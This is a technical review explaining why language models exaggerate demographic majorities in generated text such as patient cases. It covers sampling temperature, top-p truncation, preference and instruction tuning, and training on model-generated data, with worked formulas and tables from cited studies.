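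The cut-off at five diagnoses can also magnify a small difference. If two diagnoses are almost tied for fifth place, a slight change in ranking replaces one with the other, and the whole list counts as different. The researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of shared diagnoses by the number that appeared on either list. At a temperature of 0.5, average overlap ranged from 0.66 to 0.78. Two lists that differ by one diagnosis score 0.67 (4 ÷ 6), so the typical difference was about one diagnosis in five or less.

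### What temperature does to a known share

A low temperature could make a model with an accurate base rate give the most likely answer almost every time. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results to sum to 1, so the odds between any two options are also raised to the power 1/T. The table shows the effect on three starting shares.

| Share of women in the model's probabilities | T = 0.7 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.2 |
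|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 60% | 66% | 73% |
| 66% | 72% | 79% | 90% | 96% |
| 90% | 96% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If GPT-4 had learned that 66% of arthritis patients are women, the temperature of 0.7 that Zack and colleagues used would have produced about 72% women. Reaching the 97.4% they observed would take a temperature of about 0.18. At a temperature of 0.7, that result implies that GPT-4's own probability of a woman was about 93%, assuming that it made the choice in a single step.

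A starting probability of 93% would also explain why raising the temperature from 0 to 1.0 barely changed GPT-4's cases. The share of women would fall only from 100% to 93%, whereas with a starting probability of 66% it would fall from 100% to 66%.

Tsintsiper and colleagues' results also barely changed with temperature. A stable share near 50% doesn't show that individual answers were stable, because a model that favoured women in half the cases and men in the other half would stay at 50% however much its answers varied. Shares further from 50% are a better test. If GPT-4o mini had given the likelier sex a probability of two-thirds in every case, its share of "female" answers would have fallen from 70% at a temperature of 0.2 to about 57% at 1.0, but it rose to 72%. Gemini's would have risen from 36% to about 45%, but it reached only 38%. Both models' probabilities were probably already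 concentrated on one answer in most cases.

*Who Gets Unmasked?* (Che, Haque and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly small effect in stories about people in 60 occupations. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, wrote female main characters in 78.6% of stories at a temperature of 1, and in 81.7% when it always picked the most likely next word.

A temperature above 1 can undo a concentrated choice only if it is set extremely high. Reducing an answer's share from 99% to 66% would take a temperature of about 7, which would also make every other word in the text far more random. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that Phi-3, a small Microsoft model prompted to answer as members of demographic groups, gave too little variety even at high temperatures, and that choosing a temperature meant a compromise between repetitive answers and invalid ones.

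### When the settings do matter

The settings have more influence when a model's probabilities are spread out. *Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compared random sampling with beam search, which looks for the most probable complete sentence. At a temperature of 1, sampling reproduced the word frequencies of human translations fairly well. Beam search favoured whichever pronoun was more common in the training text, so it produced too many male pronouns in English and too many instances of "sie" in German, which can mean "she", "they" or "you".

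In one comparison, sampling correctly produced 35% of the instances of "she" in the reference translations, and beam search only 4%. The gap may overstate the effect of beam search, because the researchers had trained the beam-search model much less to equalise overall translation quality. But lowering the temperature of a fully trained model also moved its pronouns towards the more common gender. *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness* (2022) reports that fairness in open-ended writing also varies significantly with the generation settings.

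### How truncation removes small groups

Many systems also discard unlikely words before drawing one. The most common method, top-p sampling, sorts the words by probability and keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least p. It then rescales the probabilities of the remaining words (*Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, 2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.9 to 0.95 as the usual range for p.

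The method is meant to remove nonsense, but it can also remove sensible options. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) points out that it can exclude a word with a probability of up to 1 − p because more likely words already add up to p. After "My name", for example, the older model GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96. With p at 0.95, the program would never write "My name was".

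Top-p sampling can remove groups of patients in the same way. If a model gives "woman" a probability of 0.9 and "man" 0.1, top-p sampling at 0.9 keeps only "woman". With more than two groups, it removes the smallest ones first. If the probabilities for five groups are 60%, 20%, 12%, 5% and 3%, the first three add up to 92%, so the same threshold removes the other two and the remaining shares become 65%, 22% and 13%. The total variation distance between the original and new distributions is only 0.08, but the model would never write a case about a patient from the two smallest groups.

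Temperature and truncation have a much stronger effect together. If the program applies a temperature of 0.7 and then a top-p of 0.9, any majority of about 82% or more becomes 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, a majority of 75% is enough. About 76% of people with multiple sclerosis are women, so a model with the right base rate could make every patient with the disease a woman at a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.9. The combination still wouldn't explain GPT-4's arthritis cases, because a temperature of 0.7 raises 66% only to 72%, too low for a top-p of 0.9 to remove the men.

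### Generation without a fixed word order

Most language models write from left to right, but diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps. Che and colleagues found that the usual way of filling the blanks can exaggerate a majority even at a temperature of 1. At each step, the default program for one such model, LLaDA, draws a word for every blank and keeps the draws with the highest probabilities. If "he" has a probability of 0.6 and "she" 0.4, the program is more likely to discard and redraw a "she" than a "he".

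The researchers compared the gender of the main characters in LLaDA's stories with the model's initial probabilities. At a temperature of 1, the slope b was 1.73, where 1 would mean no exaggeration. When they changed the program to choose which blanks to fill without considering the words it had drawn, the slope fell to 0.76. But much of the text became garbled at that temperature, so changing the rule was not a practical solution.

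The default program could even reverse a majority. LLaDA initially gave a manager a 66% probability of being female, but only 21% of its finished stories about managers had a female one. Favouring likely words can't cause this reversal alone. Che and colleagues found that the order of writing also matters, because starting with the words predicted most confidently tended to create a context that suggested a man before the program reached the first pronoun.

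## How training after pretraining narrows the range of outputs

GPT-4's arthritis cases imply that, before temperature was applied, the model gave a probability of about 93% to the patient being a woman. Women make up 66% of real patients, and the training text seems to explain little of the difference, so post-training is a plausible cause. Pretraining penalises a model when its probabilities differ from the proportions in its text. Most post-training instead judges responses one at a time, so it can miss an excess of women across many cases when each case is acceptable on its own.

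### What preference training aims for

Preference training often begins with people comparing pairs of responses. A second model, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the kinds of responses people prefer, and developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. They also subtract a penalty from the score if the language model moves too far from an earlier copy of itself, called the reference model, because a model trained on the score alone can drift into odd text that scores well.

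Let π(y) be the probability that the model gives to a response y, π_ref(y) the reference model's probability, and r(y) the reward. Training tries to maximise

average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y))

where both averages are over the responses that the model writes. The second average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is 0 when the two models are identical, and β sets how heavily it counts.

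At the maximum, moving a little probability from one response to another cannot raise the total. That is true only if r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ π_ref(y)) has the same value for every response. Rearranging gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β)

where ∝ means that the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. For a choice between two otherwise identical cases, one about a woman and one about a man, this becomes

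logit(new share) = logit(reference share) + (reward for the woman − reward for the man) ÷ β

If the reward gap between groups is the same for every disease, preference training only shifts the model's outputs toward the group with the higher reward. It exaggerates existing differences between diseases if mentioning a group earns more reward for the diseases where the reference model already mentions that group more often.

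### Typicality bias

Raters may reward text in just that way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text, apart from its quality, and call this typicality bias. They point to psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and find easily processed statements more truthful. In their model, the reward is the response's true quality plus α × log π_ref(y), so a response earns more if the reference model finds it more likely. Substituting this into the formula gives

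π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality ÷ β)

When two responses are equally good, the last factor cancels, which leaves sharpening with an exponent of 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the exponent is 2, and a 66% share of women becomes 79%. If α is four times β, the exponent is 5 and the share becomes 96.5%.

After allowing for the temperature of 0.7, GPT-4's cases would need exponents of about 3.8 for arthritis, 1.9 for multiple sclerosis and 2.0 for sarcoidosis. An α roughly equal to β would fit multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, but not arthritis unless the reference model already overstated the share of arthritis patients who are women.

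Zhang and colleagues estimated α from HelpSteer, a collection of responses that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, and measured how likely each response was under two large base models. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, each with an uncertainty of 0.07, so people tended to rate the more typical of two equally correct responses as more helpful. Some of this preference may reflect quality rather than familiarity, because clear, well-organised writing may also be more predictable.

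The estimates support the direction of typicality bias's effect on a patient's sex, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, report that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, the exponent would be 6.7, which would turn a 66% share into 99%. But Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-likelihood per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. In a case of 300 tokens, swapping "man" for "woman" changes the average by a three-hundredth as much as the total. Dividing α by 300 to account for this gives an exponent of 1.02, which leaves the share at 66%. Reward models also score on different scales, and the same β is a weaker penalty when the scores are larger.

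### How a small preference becomes a large one

The same objective can narrow outputs without any typicality bias. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) show in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that differences in reward affect probabilities exponentially. With β at 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward output by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. They conclude that a model can lose nearly all its variety because training has worked correctly, whichever algorithm the developers use.

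The analysis also covers responses with equal rewards, which are common when a program simply marks answers right or wrong. In this case, the formula keeps the reference model's proportions whatever the value of β. A grader that gives the same reward regardless of a patient's sex would preserve the share of women whether it was 66% or 93%. Equal rewards can therefore explain why post-training fails to correct an excess, but not how the excess arises.

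In practice, training can narrow a model's outputs even when acceptable answers earn equal rewards, because the model learns only from the responses sampled during training. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) prove in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that a correct answer is more likely to gain probability if the base model already favours it, since training is more likely to sample and reward it. Suppose "man" and "woman" are both acceptable answers and a model answers "man" 5% of the time. Then 44% of batches of 16 answers would contain no "man", and training on those batches would reward only "woman".

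Disagreement among raters has an even stronger effect. Slocum and colleagues consider two responses, one of which a share p of raters prefers. A standard reward model turns this into a reward gap of log(p ÷ (1 − p)), so the trained model's odds are

reference odds × (p ÷ (1 − p))^(1/β)

If 80% of raters prefer one of two responses, β is 0.1 and the reference model gives each response equally often, the trained model's odds of giving the majority's choice are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one (99.9999%).

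Much smaller preferences would still change who appears in generated text. The table applies the formula, with β = 0.1 and invented rater preferences, to two reference models that have learned the real share of women among arthritis patients (66%) and US chefs (23%).

| Raters who prefer the version with a woman | Arthritis patients who are women | Chefs who are women |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 47% | 12% |
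| 50% | 66% | 23% |
| 52% | 81% | 40% |
| 55% | 94% | 69% |

A 55–45 preference for women among raters would turn the male majority among chefs into a female one. Van der Linden and colleagues found this reversal in all four of their models. Rater preferences could therefore explain some of the uniform tilts towards men or women, although the calculation assumes that raters see pairs differing only in sex and that training reaches its optimum.

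Researchers disagree about which part of the objective causes the collapse. Slocum and colleagues blame the KL penalty, while *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward and treats the penalty as a counterweight. The formula supports the second account in one respect, because removing the penalty would leave only the highest-scoring responses. With the penalty, every response that the reference model can produce keeps some probability, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves. Slocum and colleagues object that β controls both how closely the model follows the reference and how varied its outputs are, so developers can't give raters' preferences heavy weight without losing variety.

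Slocum and colleagues trained a Mistral model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which aims at the same optimum as reinforcement learning from human feedback but without a separate reward model. When the model wrote 100 two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, it often gave the doctor the same name and gender.

### One model answer per prompt

Instruction tuning can also narrow outputs, even though it uses no raters or rewards. It applies the same penalty as pretraining to a set of example responses, so the result depends on how varied those examples are. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) note in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that if each prompt comes with a single target response, the penalty is lowest when the model gives that response a probability of 1. Training on a request for an arthritis case with one example response about a woman therefore makes the model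 more likely to describe women. Examples about men in response to similar requests would counteract this. If the examples followed real proportions, the penalty would be lowest when the model matched them.

Dierking and colleagues deliberately trained models on one-sided answers to questions about everyday decisions, where each option reflects one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. For each value, they trained one copy of a model towards each side. After a small fraction of the first pass through the data, the copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 chose the side they had been trained on for nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training. Preference training also made the trained side increasingly dominant in the two models they tried it on.

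These results concern values rather than demographics, and ordinary training data is less one-sided. But they show that a tendency learned on some topics can spread to others. Instruction tuning could therefore affect the patients a model writes about even if none of the tuning examples include patients.

### Comparing models before and after tuning

The most direct test of post-training is to give the same task to a base model and its tuned version. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, did this for three families of small open models. They stated a set of probabilities in the prompt and asked for one answer at a time, sampling 200 answers at temperature 1 for each of five targets: a fair coin, a 70–30 split, an even choice among five numbers and two uneven choices among five.

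The table gives the total variation distance from the target. On the 70–30 target, a model that always gives the likelier answer scores 0.30.

| Family | Base model, average of five targets | Tuned model, average of five targets | Base model, 70–30 target | Tuned model, 70–30 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.30 |

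On average, tuning made all three families worse at following the stated proportions. The base models were also unreliable, and each missed both uneven five-way targets by more than 0.20.

Mistral's developers describe its tuning as supervised, with no preference stage, so raters who favour typical text can't have narrowed its outputs directly. They could have done so indirectly if preference-trained models wrote some of its example responses, but training on examples with only one answer per prompt is a simpler explanation.

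Llama's tuned model came within two points of the 70–30 target, closer than its base model did. Of the five targets, this one is closest to the sex ratio in arthritis. Tuning therefore doesn't always make a model pick a two-to-one majority almost every time.

Jang and colleagues showed the base models three worked examples, since base models don't reliably follow instructions, but gave the tuned models only the instruction. This weakens the comparison, because the examples might have helped the base models vary their answers.

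A further experiment removed this difference by giving every version of a model the same prompt with the same examples. Tuning changes a model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its probabilities. To create the versions, the researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, then added different fractions of that change back to the base model. For OLMo 2, the change came from instruction tuning alone.

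| Fraction of the change added | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | 125% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, distance from target | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| OLMo 2, probability of top answer | 40% | 40% | 43% | 46% | 48% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5, distance from target | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |
| Qwen2.5, probability of top answer | 59% | 61% | 64% | 70% | 85% | 95% |

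Both models moved further from the targets as the researchers added more of the change from tuning. At 125% of that change, which exaggerates the effect of tuning, they were further away than the released models.

The two families appear to have gone wrong in different ways, judging by the probability of the top answer. Perfect sampling would give the top answer an average probability of 46% across the five targets. Qwen2.5 reached 85%, a clear collapse. OLMo 2 reached only 48% after instruction tuning, so its average concentration was about right even though its distance from the targets had grown. Errors on different targets could cancel out in that average, or the model may have favoured the wrong answers. A larger distance from the targets therefore does not always mean a narrower range of outputs.

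### Which stage does the damage

OLMo 2's developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training, so Jang and colleagues could measure the change at each stage. The average distance from the five targets was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Instruction tuning and preference training each added about 0.09, while reinforcement learning added about 0.03. Each stage starts from the previous one, so these figures don't show what any stage would do alone.

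Additional training does not by itself harm sampling. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 but is trained on trillions more tokens that are not instructions. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203, while the tuned version's was 0.540. The tuned models in the study could still describe a distribution they failed to sample from, so tuning had not simply erased their knowledge of the proportions.

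The stage at which outputs lose variety also depends on the training data. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of OLMo 3, the next generation of the same model family, on 15 tasks including summaries, code, mathematics and stories. They generated 16 outputs per prompt and measured how much they differed in meaning. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

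| Version of OLMo 3 | Instruction tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think (reasons before answering) | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct (answers directly) | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero (reinforcement learning only) | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training with different data. Think's instruction tuning used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from only two other models, and Think lost most of its variety at this stage. Instruct's developers started from that narrowed model and trained it on examples from a wider range of sources. This restored a median of 40% of the lost variety, so instruction tuning can widen a model's outputs as well as narrow them.

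Reinforcement learning had little effect on variety, although the Think and Instruct versions used no KL penalty at this stage (β = 0), and without one nothing in the objective prevents a complete collapse. However, many correct answers earn the same reward, and developers stop training long before the model reaches the optimum. The formula therefore predicts the direction of the change better than its size.

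Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes, so losing it is useful. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only the correct answers to a set of Python programming problems, only 38% of the loss remained. But less variety in the sex of patients with arthritis doesn't mean fewer mistakes, because both men and women get arthritis.

The tuned models often expressed similar content in more varied words. On a creative writing task, Think's variety of wording, a measure of distinct phrases, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Docking and colleagues' patient cases similarly varied in wording but overstated the majority.

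Switching off Think's reasoning did not bring the variety back. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the narrowing is in the weights and that a different output format can't undo it. Their result covers one family of models, and Foster's test with letters suggests that it doesn't hold for all of them. In that test, one model's outputs became much more varied without reasoning.

### Occupations across the stages of OLMo 3

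Demographic proportions have to be measured separately from overall variety. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, measured gender proportions in short stories about workers in 15 occupations. The prompts gave each worker's occupation and whether they had attended university, but not their gender. The researchers collected 9,600 stories from a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model at four stages of training and used another model to identify each main character's gender.

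Compared with the base model, the odds of a female character were 2.31 times as high after instruction tuning (95% interval 1.72–3.11), 2.77 times after preference training (1.65–4.65) and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning (2.14–4.62). The first increase is well established, but the intervals overlap heavily, so the later increases are less certain.

This is a different kind of change from the steady worsening that Jang and colleagues found in OLMo 2, although the two look similar. Multiplying the odds by 3.14 in every occupation shifts the log-odds towards women by about 1.14. It would turn a female share of 90% into 97%, 50% into 76% and 23% into 48%. This shift exaggerates female majorities and shrinks male ones, whereas sharpening would enlarge both.

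The base model already overrepresented women relative to the US workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations studied. After post-training, the model still overrepresented them in all but the most male-dominated of the 15 jobs. It also kept its occupational stereotypes. Across all stages, the odds that the model wrote a woman were 8.21 times as high for secretaries as for artists, and 0.006 times as high for carpenters as for artists.

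The study can't rule out that post-training also exaggerated stereotypes, because its statistical model assumes that each stage multiplies the odds by the same amount in every occupation. If post-training had made nurses more female and carpenters more male, on top of the general tilt, the published odds ratios would not show it. Fitting a separate slope for each stage would show whether this happened. The base model also had to continue an unfinished story, while the tuned versions received an instruction, and this difference could account for part of the large first step.

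About three-quarters of the total shift, measured in log-odds, appeared during instruction tuning, before OLMo 3's preference training began, so rater preferences can't have directly caused most of it. Gadhia and colleagues looked for a cause in the 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples. Female words such as "she" and "mother" were 7.7% more common than male ones, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. They conclude that neither imbalance explains the shift.

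Their search may have missed the most relevant text. They counted the gender of workers in the users' side of each conversation, but instruction tuning normally trains a model to write the responses, which could feature many more women than the requests do. According to Karouzos and colleagues, OLMo 3's Instruct version also learned from earlier reasoning examples, which this count would not include, and some of its later examples came from OpenAI's models. If those models already favoured female characters, OLMo 3 could have learned the same bias from them.

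The two studies of OLMo 3 also have different results for variety. Karouzos and colleagues found that post-training sharply reduced differences in meaning between stories, but most of Gadhia and colleagues' measurements show an increase in variety. One reason may be that the base model's stories in Gadhia and colleagues' occupation study all began with a set opening, such as "The carpenter is", which could have made them more alike. Even so, the occupation study shows that a demographic tilt can grow without the stories becoming more uniform.

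### When tuned models are too varied

Fine-tuning can also bring a model's variety closer to that of real people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by how often two independent answers to the same prompt match. Two random arthritis patients have the same sex 55% of the time (0.66² + 0.34²), while two of GPT-4's arthritis cases do 95% of the time. The ratio of the model's rate to the real one is 1.7. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary too little, and a ratio below 1 means they vary too much.

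Errors from training on a limited sample can provably make a model's answers either too similar or too varied. Random differences between training runs make answers match more often. For example, if one run learns that 56% of arthritis patients are women and another learns 76%, their average of 66% is correct, but two answers from the same run match 57% of the time on average, instead of the 55% expected if both runs had learned 66%. A model that starts with its probabilities spread too evenly gives answers that match too rarely, and training on too few examples may leave it that way.

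Experiments with small models trained from random weights on an artificial language confirmed this. The models' outputs were too varied with the fewest examples but too narrow with most of the larger samples. Of four existing instruction-tuned models, the two Qwen models wrote Python programs that varied more than people's accepted solutions, and the two Gemma models wrote programs that varied less.

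The Qwen result shows that a tuned model can be too varied, but it doesn't show that tuning caused this, because the study didn't test the versions before instruction tuning. Some of the extra variety may also be mistakes, because the human programs had all passed a correctness check, while the models' programs only had to be readable as Python.

The same four models mostly gave too narrow a range of survey answers. The researchers gave each model a person's demographic details, such as age, sex and education, and compared its answers with those of real respondents in three large surveys. Three of the models had typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 or more real answers, all four came within 10% of the correct variety on every survey. Smaller samples could make the mismatch worse. Qwen3.5-2B started near the right level, but its ratio rose to 2.22 after fine-tuning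 on a small set of answers from the US General Social Survey, then fell again with more data.

These findings are compatible with the narrowing that Jang and colleagues observed, because the training examples differ. A survey records many people's conflicting answers to the same question, so a model must spread its probabilities across those answers to fit them well. A typical instruction-tuning set gives one polished answer to each request. The same training method can therefore add or remove variety, depending on the examples.

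The ratio doesn't depend on which group is the majority, so it can be correct even when the proportions are wrong. A model that made 66% of arthritis patients men would match the real variety exactly, although 66% of real patients are women.

### Training on the output of earlier models

Rare groups can also disappear when models learn from text that other models wrote, even if no rater or reward favours the majority. Suppose a group makes up 2% of patients, and a model that has learned the exact share writes 200 cases to train the next model. On average, four of the cases will be from the group, but about one set in 57 will contain none. If each model trains only on the previous model's cases, the share drifts up or down by chance in every round. Once it reaches zero, it stays there, because later models have no examples of the group. Across many such chains of models, the average share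 stays at 2%, because 98% of chains eventually lose the group and the other 2% eventually write only about that group.

When a model is trained repeatedly on its own output, the spread of that output depends on whether the original data is kept. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) analyses this for numerical data that follows a bell curve. The spread eventually shrinks to zero if each round's output replaces the previous training data, but it settles at a stable level if the original data and all later outputs stay in the training set. When each round adds 200 samples, the paper's formula gives a final variance of about 99% of the original.

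Filtering the outputs can remove this protection. Developers often keep only the generated examples that look best, and small institutions may have little real data to judge them by. A hospital might keep the generated patient records that most resemble those of its own patients. Qiao and colleagues prove that if a filter always favours examples near one target, the spread shrinks to zero even when the original data stays in the training set. The proof concerns the extremes of a numerical distribution rather than demographic groups, but a filter that prefers typical patients would similarly tend to remove rare ones.

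Sharpening would speed up the loss because its exponents multiply across rounds. A single round with an exponent of 1.5 turns a 66% share of women into 73%. If each new model learned its predecessor's proportions exactly and then sharpened them by the same amount, three rounds would give a combined exponent of about 3.4 and raise the share to 90%.

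## Knowing a prevalence versus sampling from it

A model can know a prevalence without sampling from it. Here, "knowing" a prevalence means only that the model gives roughly the right figure when asked.

### From extreme outputs to missing knowledge

Tsintsiper and colleagues infer what language models know from a count of their outputs. They concede that learned prevalence could in theory explain their models' unanimous "female" labels for psychiatric patients, but reject this because the real sex ratio is much less extreme. They add that language models learn patterns of language rather than storing "explicit epidemiological priors", and that the sources of these patterns include textbooks and teaching cases that present mood disorders as women's illnesses. They also point out that the skew was large, stable and the same in all four models.

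But models that had learned the real ratio and always gave the more likely answer would produce the same labels. Their answers would also be stable and agree perfectly, so neither stability nor agreement shows that the models haven't learned the ratio.

A model that learns patterns in language can also learn facts about prevalence. "Depression is about twice as common in women as in men" is one such pattern, and a model can learn it from medical text without analyzing epidemiological data.

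The researchers say that "empirical studies" attribute such extreme outputs to stereotype completion and distributional collapse "rather than prevalence learning". They cite only *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) for this. That paper predates all four models, so it can't include measurements of them.

A proper test would compare the real share of women, the share a model states, and the share in its outputs. Tsintsiper and colleagues did not ask their models to state a prevalence. Researchers have made this comparison for other subjects, mainly survey answers.

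### Three ways to obtain a distribution

Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, named the difference the knowledge-to-simulation gap. They asked models how groups such as Democrats or women would answer survey questions, and obtained the predicted distributions in three ways:

- The model stated a percentage for each answer.
- The model wrote a list of 30 answers, as if 30 members of the group had replied.
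- The researchers read the probability that the model gave each answer as its next token.

A test with a biased coin showed how much the method of eliciting a distribution matters. The prompt gave the probability of heads, so the model didn't have to recall it. Its token probabilities were still far from that figure, but its stated percentages and its lists of 30 flips came much closer.

The main experiment used 100 questions about US opinion, 100 about international opinion, and people's interest in 235 books. The table gives the average total variation distance from the real answers. The researchers define the gap as the penalty, which is how much farther lists are from the real answers than stated percentages are.

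| Model | Stated percentages | List of 30 answers | Token probabilities | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 | 21% |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – | 21% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 | 35% |
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – | 44% |

Giving every answer an equal share would score 0.363. All five models beat this score when they stated percentages, but the three models measured by their token probabilities all did worse than it.

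Part of the penalty may be due to chance. Even 30 random draws from the true distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. If this sampling error were independent of the error in the stated percentages, it would typically raise GPT-3.5's distance from 0.291 to about 0.313 and Claude Opus's from 0.226 to about 0.254. Chance could then explain most of GPT-3.5's penalty but only about a quarter of Claude Opus's.

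The published penalty is also the wrong one for patient cases that a model writes one at a time, because those cases depend on token probabilities. When calculated from token probabilities, GPT-4's penalty is 140%, since 0.550 is 2.4 times 0.229.

Better sampling would not remove every error. Among real Democrats, 33% said they were "very unlikely" to read a book, but models answering as Democrats gave that response 13% of the time. Meister and colleagues suggest that the models lacked information about the groups' opinions.

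### A majority of one marble

Token probabilities can be extremely one-sided even when the prompt makes the options almost equally likely. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues, 2024) tested models on sentences about someone drawing a marble blindly from a bag. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, the chance of red is just over 50%, but GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. Sharpening the true probabilities to that level would take an exponent of more than 500.

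The researchers tested 12 tuned models on 165,000 marble problems. A rule that always gives 70% to the more numerous colour was more accurate than any of the models.

The favoured option was sometimes the less likely one. When the prompt mentioned purple marbles before white ones, GPT-4o mini favoured purple in all 100 problems, even though there were more white marbles in half of them. Its preference depended on the colours and their order. A model can therefore concentrate on one answer for reasons unrelated to the proportions, and a similar preference for "man" or "woman" could produce a majority that doesn't exist among real patients.

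### Proportions that GPT-4o could describe but not sample

Jang and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models pointed to post-training as a cause of poor sampling. They also tested whether a tuned model could describe the distributions it failed to sample from. They gave GPT-4o five sets of proportions, one at a time, and asked for a single answer in each of 200 separate calls. One set was a 70–30 split between A and B, and another was an even split between 1 and 5 that excluded the numbers in between.

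For all five, GPT-4o gave the same answer in at least 98% of calls. With the even split, it followed the instruction to avoid the excluded numbers but answered 1 every time. With the 70–30 split, it always answered A, and when the researchers swapped the percentages, it always answered B. GPT-4o was using the proportions to find the more likely answer and then giving only that answer.

GPT-4o came much closer to the target distributions when it described a distribution in one call than when it gave separate answers. On an overlapping set of five targets, its separate answers were 0.52 from the target on average. Its stated percentages and its lists of 20 answers were both 0.03 away on average, and neither missed any target by more than 0.05. None of seven attempts to improve the prompt for separate answers brought the average distance below 0.43.

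In one of those attempts, the prompt told GPT-4o to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and use it to choose an answer. For the 70–30 split, that means answering A if the number is below 0.7. GPT-4o applied this rule correctly in all 200 responses, but its numbers all lay between 0.23 and 0.65, so the answer was always A. It had the right proportions and the right procedure, but its numbers were not random enough. When the researchers asked only for a random whole number from 1 to 10, it answered 7 in 97% of calls.

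As with GPT-4's cases of arthritis, multiple sclerosis and sarcoidosis, GPT-4o's token probabilities don't look like an evenly sharpened version of the targets, because no single exponent fits every split. The exponent needed is the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the model's top two answers, divided by the corresponding logarithm for the target. It is about 17 for the 70–30 split, 7 for a 50–30–20 split, and more than 55 for a five-way split led by 40% and 30%.

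The accurate lists were not random samples. GPT-4o wrote ten lists of 20 answers for each target, with the answers in almost the same order each time. Its coin tosses tended to alternate. When asked for a list of only one answer, it did no better than in separate calls. A list seems to help because the model can plan the whole set, or at least take account of earlier answers.

Five other tuned models also produced accurate lists, but their separate answers varied more. For the 70–30 split, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer 77% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the same answer every time. The later GPT-6 Luna almost always chose the likelier letter in Foster's test, so GPT-5.4's result isn't part of a steady improvement.

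These experiments isolate a failure of sampling, but they provide little evidence about knowledge. The prompts contained the proportions, so GPT-4o could describe them by repeating the prompt.

### Survey answers that the prompt does not contain

In a second experiment by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o had to supply the proportions itself. They took 100 questions with five-point answer scales from surveys by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They asked GPT-4o once per question for the percentage of people who would choose each answer, which gave them a description. They also gave GPT-4o the race, sex, age, education, income and party of 100 invented Americans and asked how each would answer, which gave them a simulation.

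The described distributions differed from the real answers by an average of 0.22, and the simulated distributions differed by 0.46. Basing the simulations on descriptions of each question's real respondents didn't help (0.48), so a poor choice of invented people doesn't explain why the simulated distributions were less accurate than the described ones.

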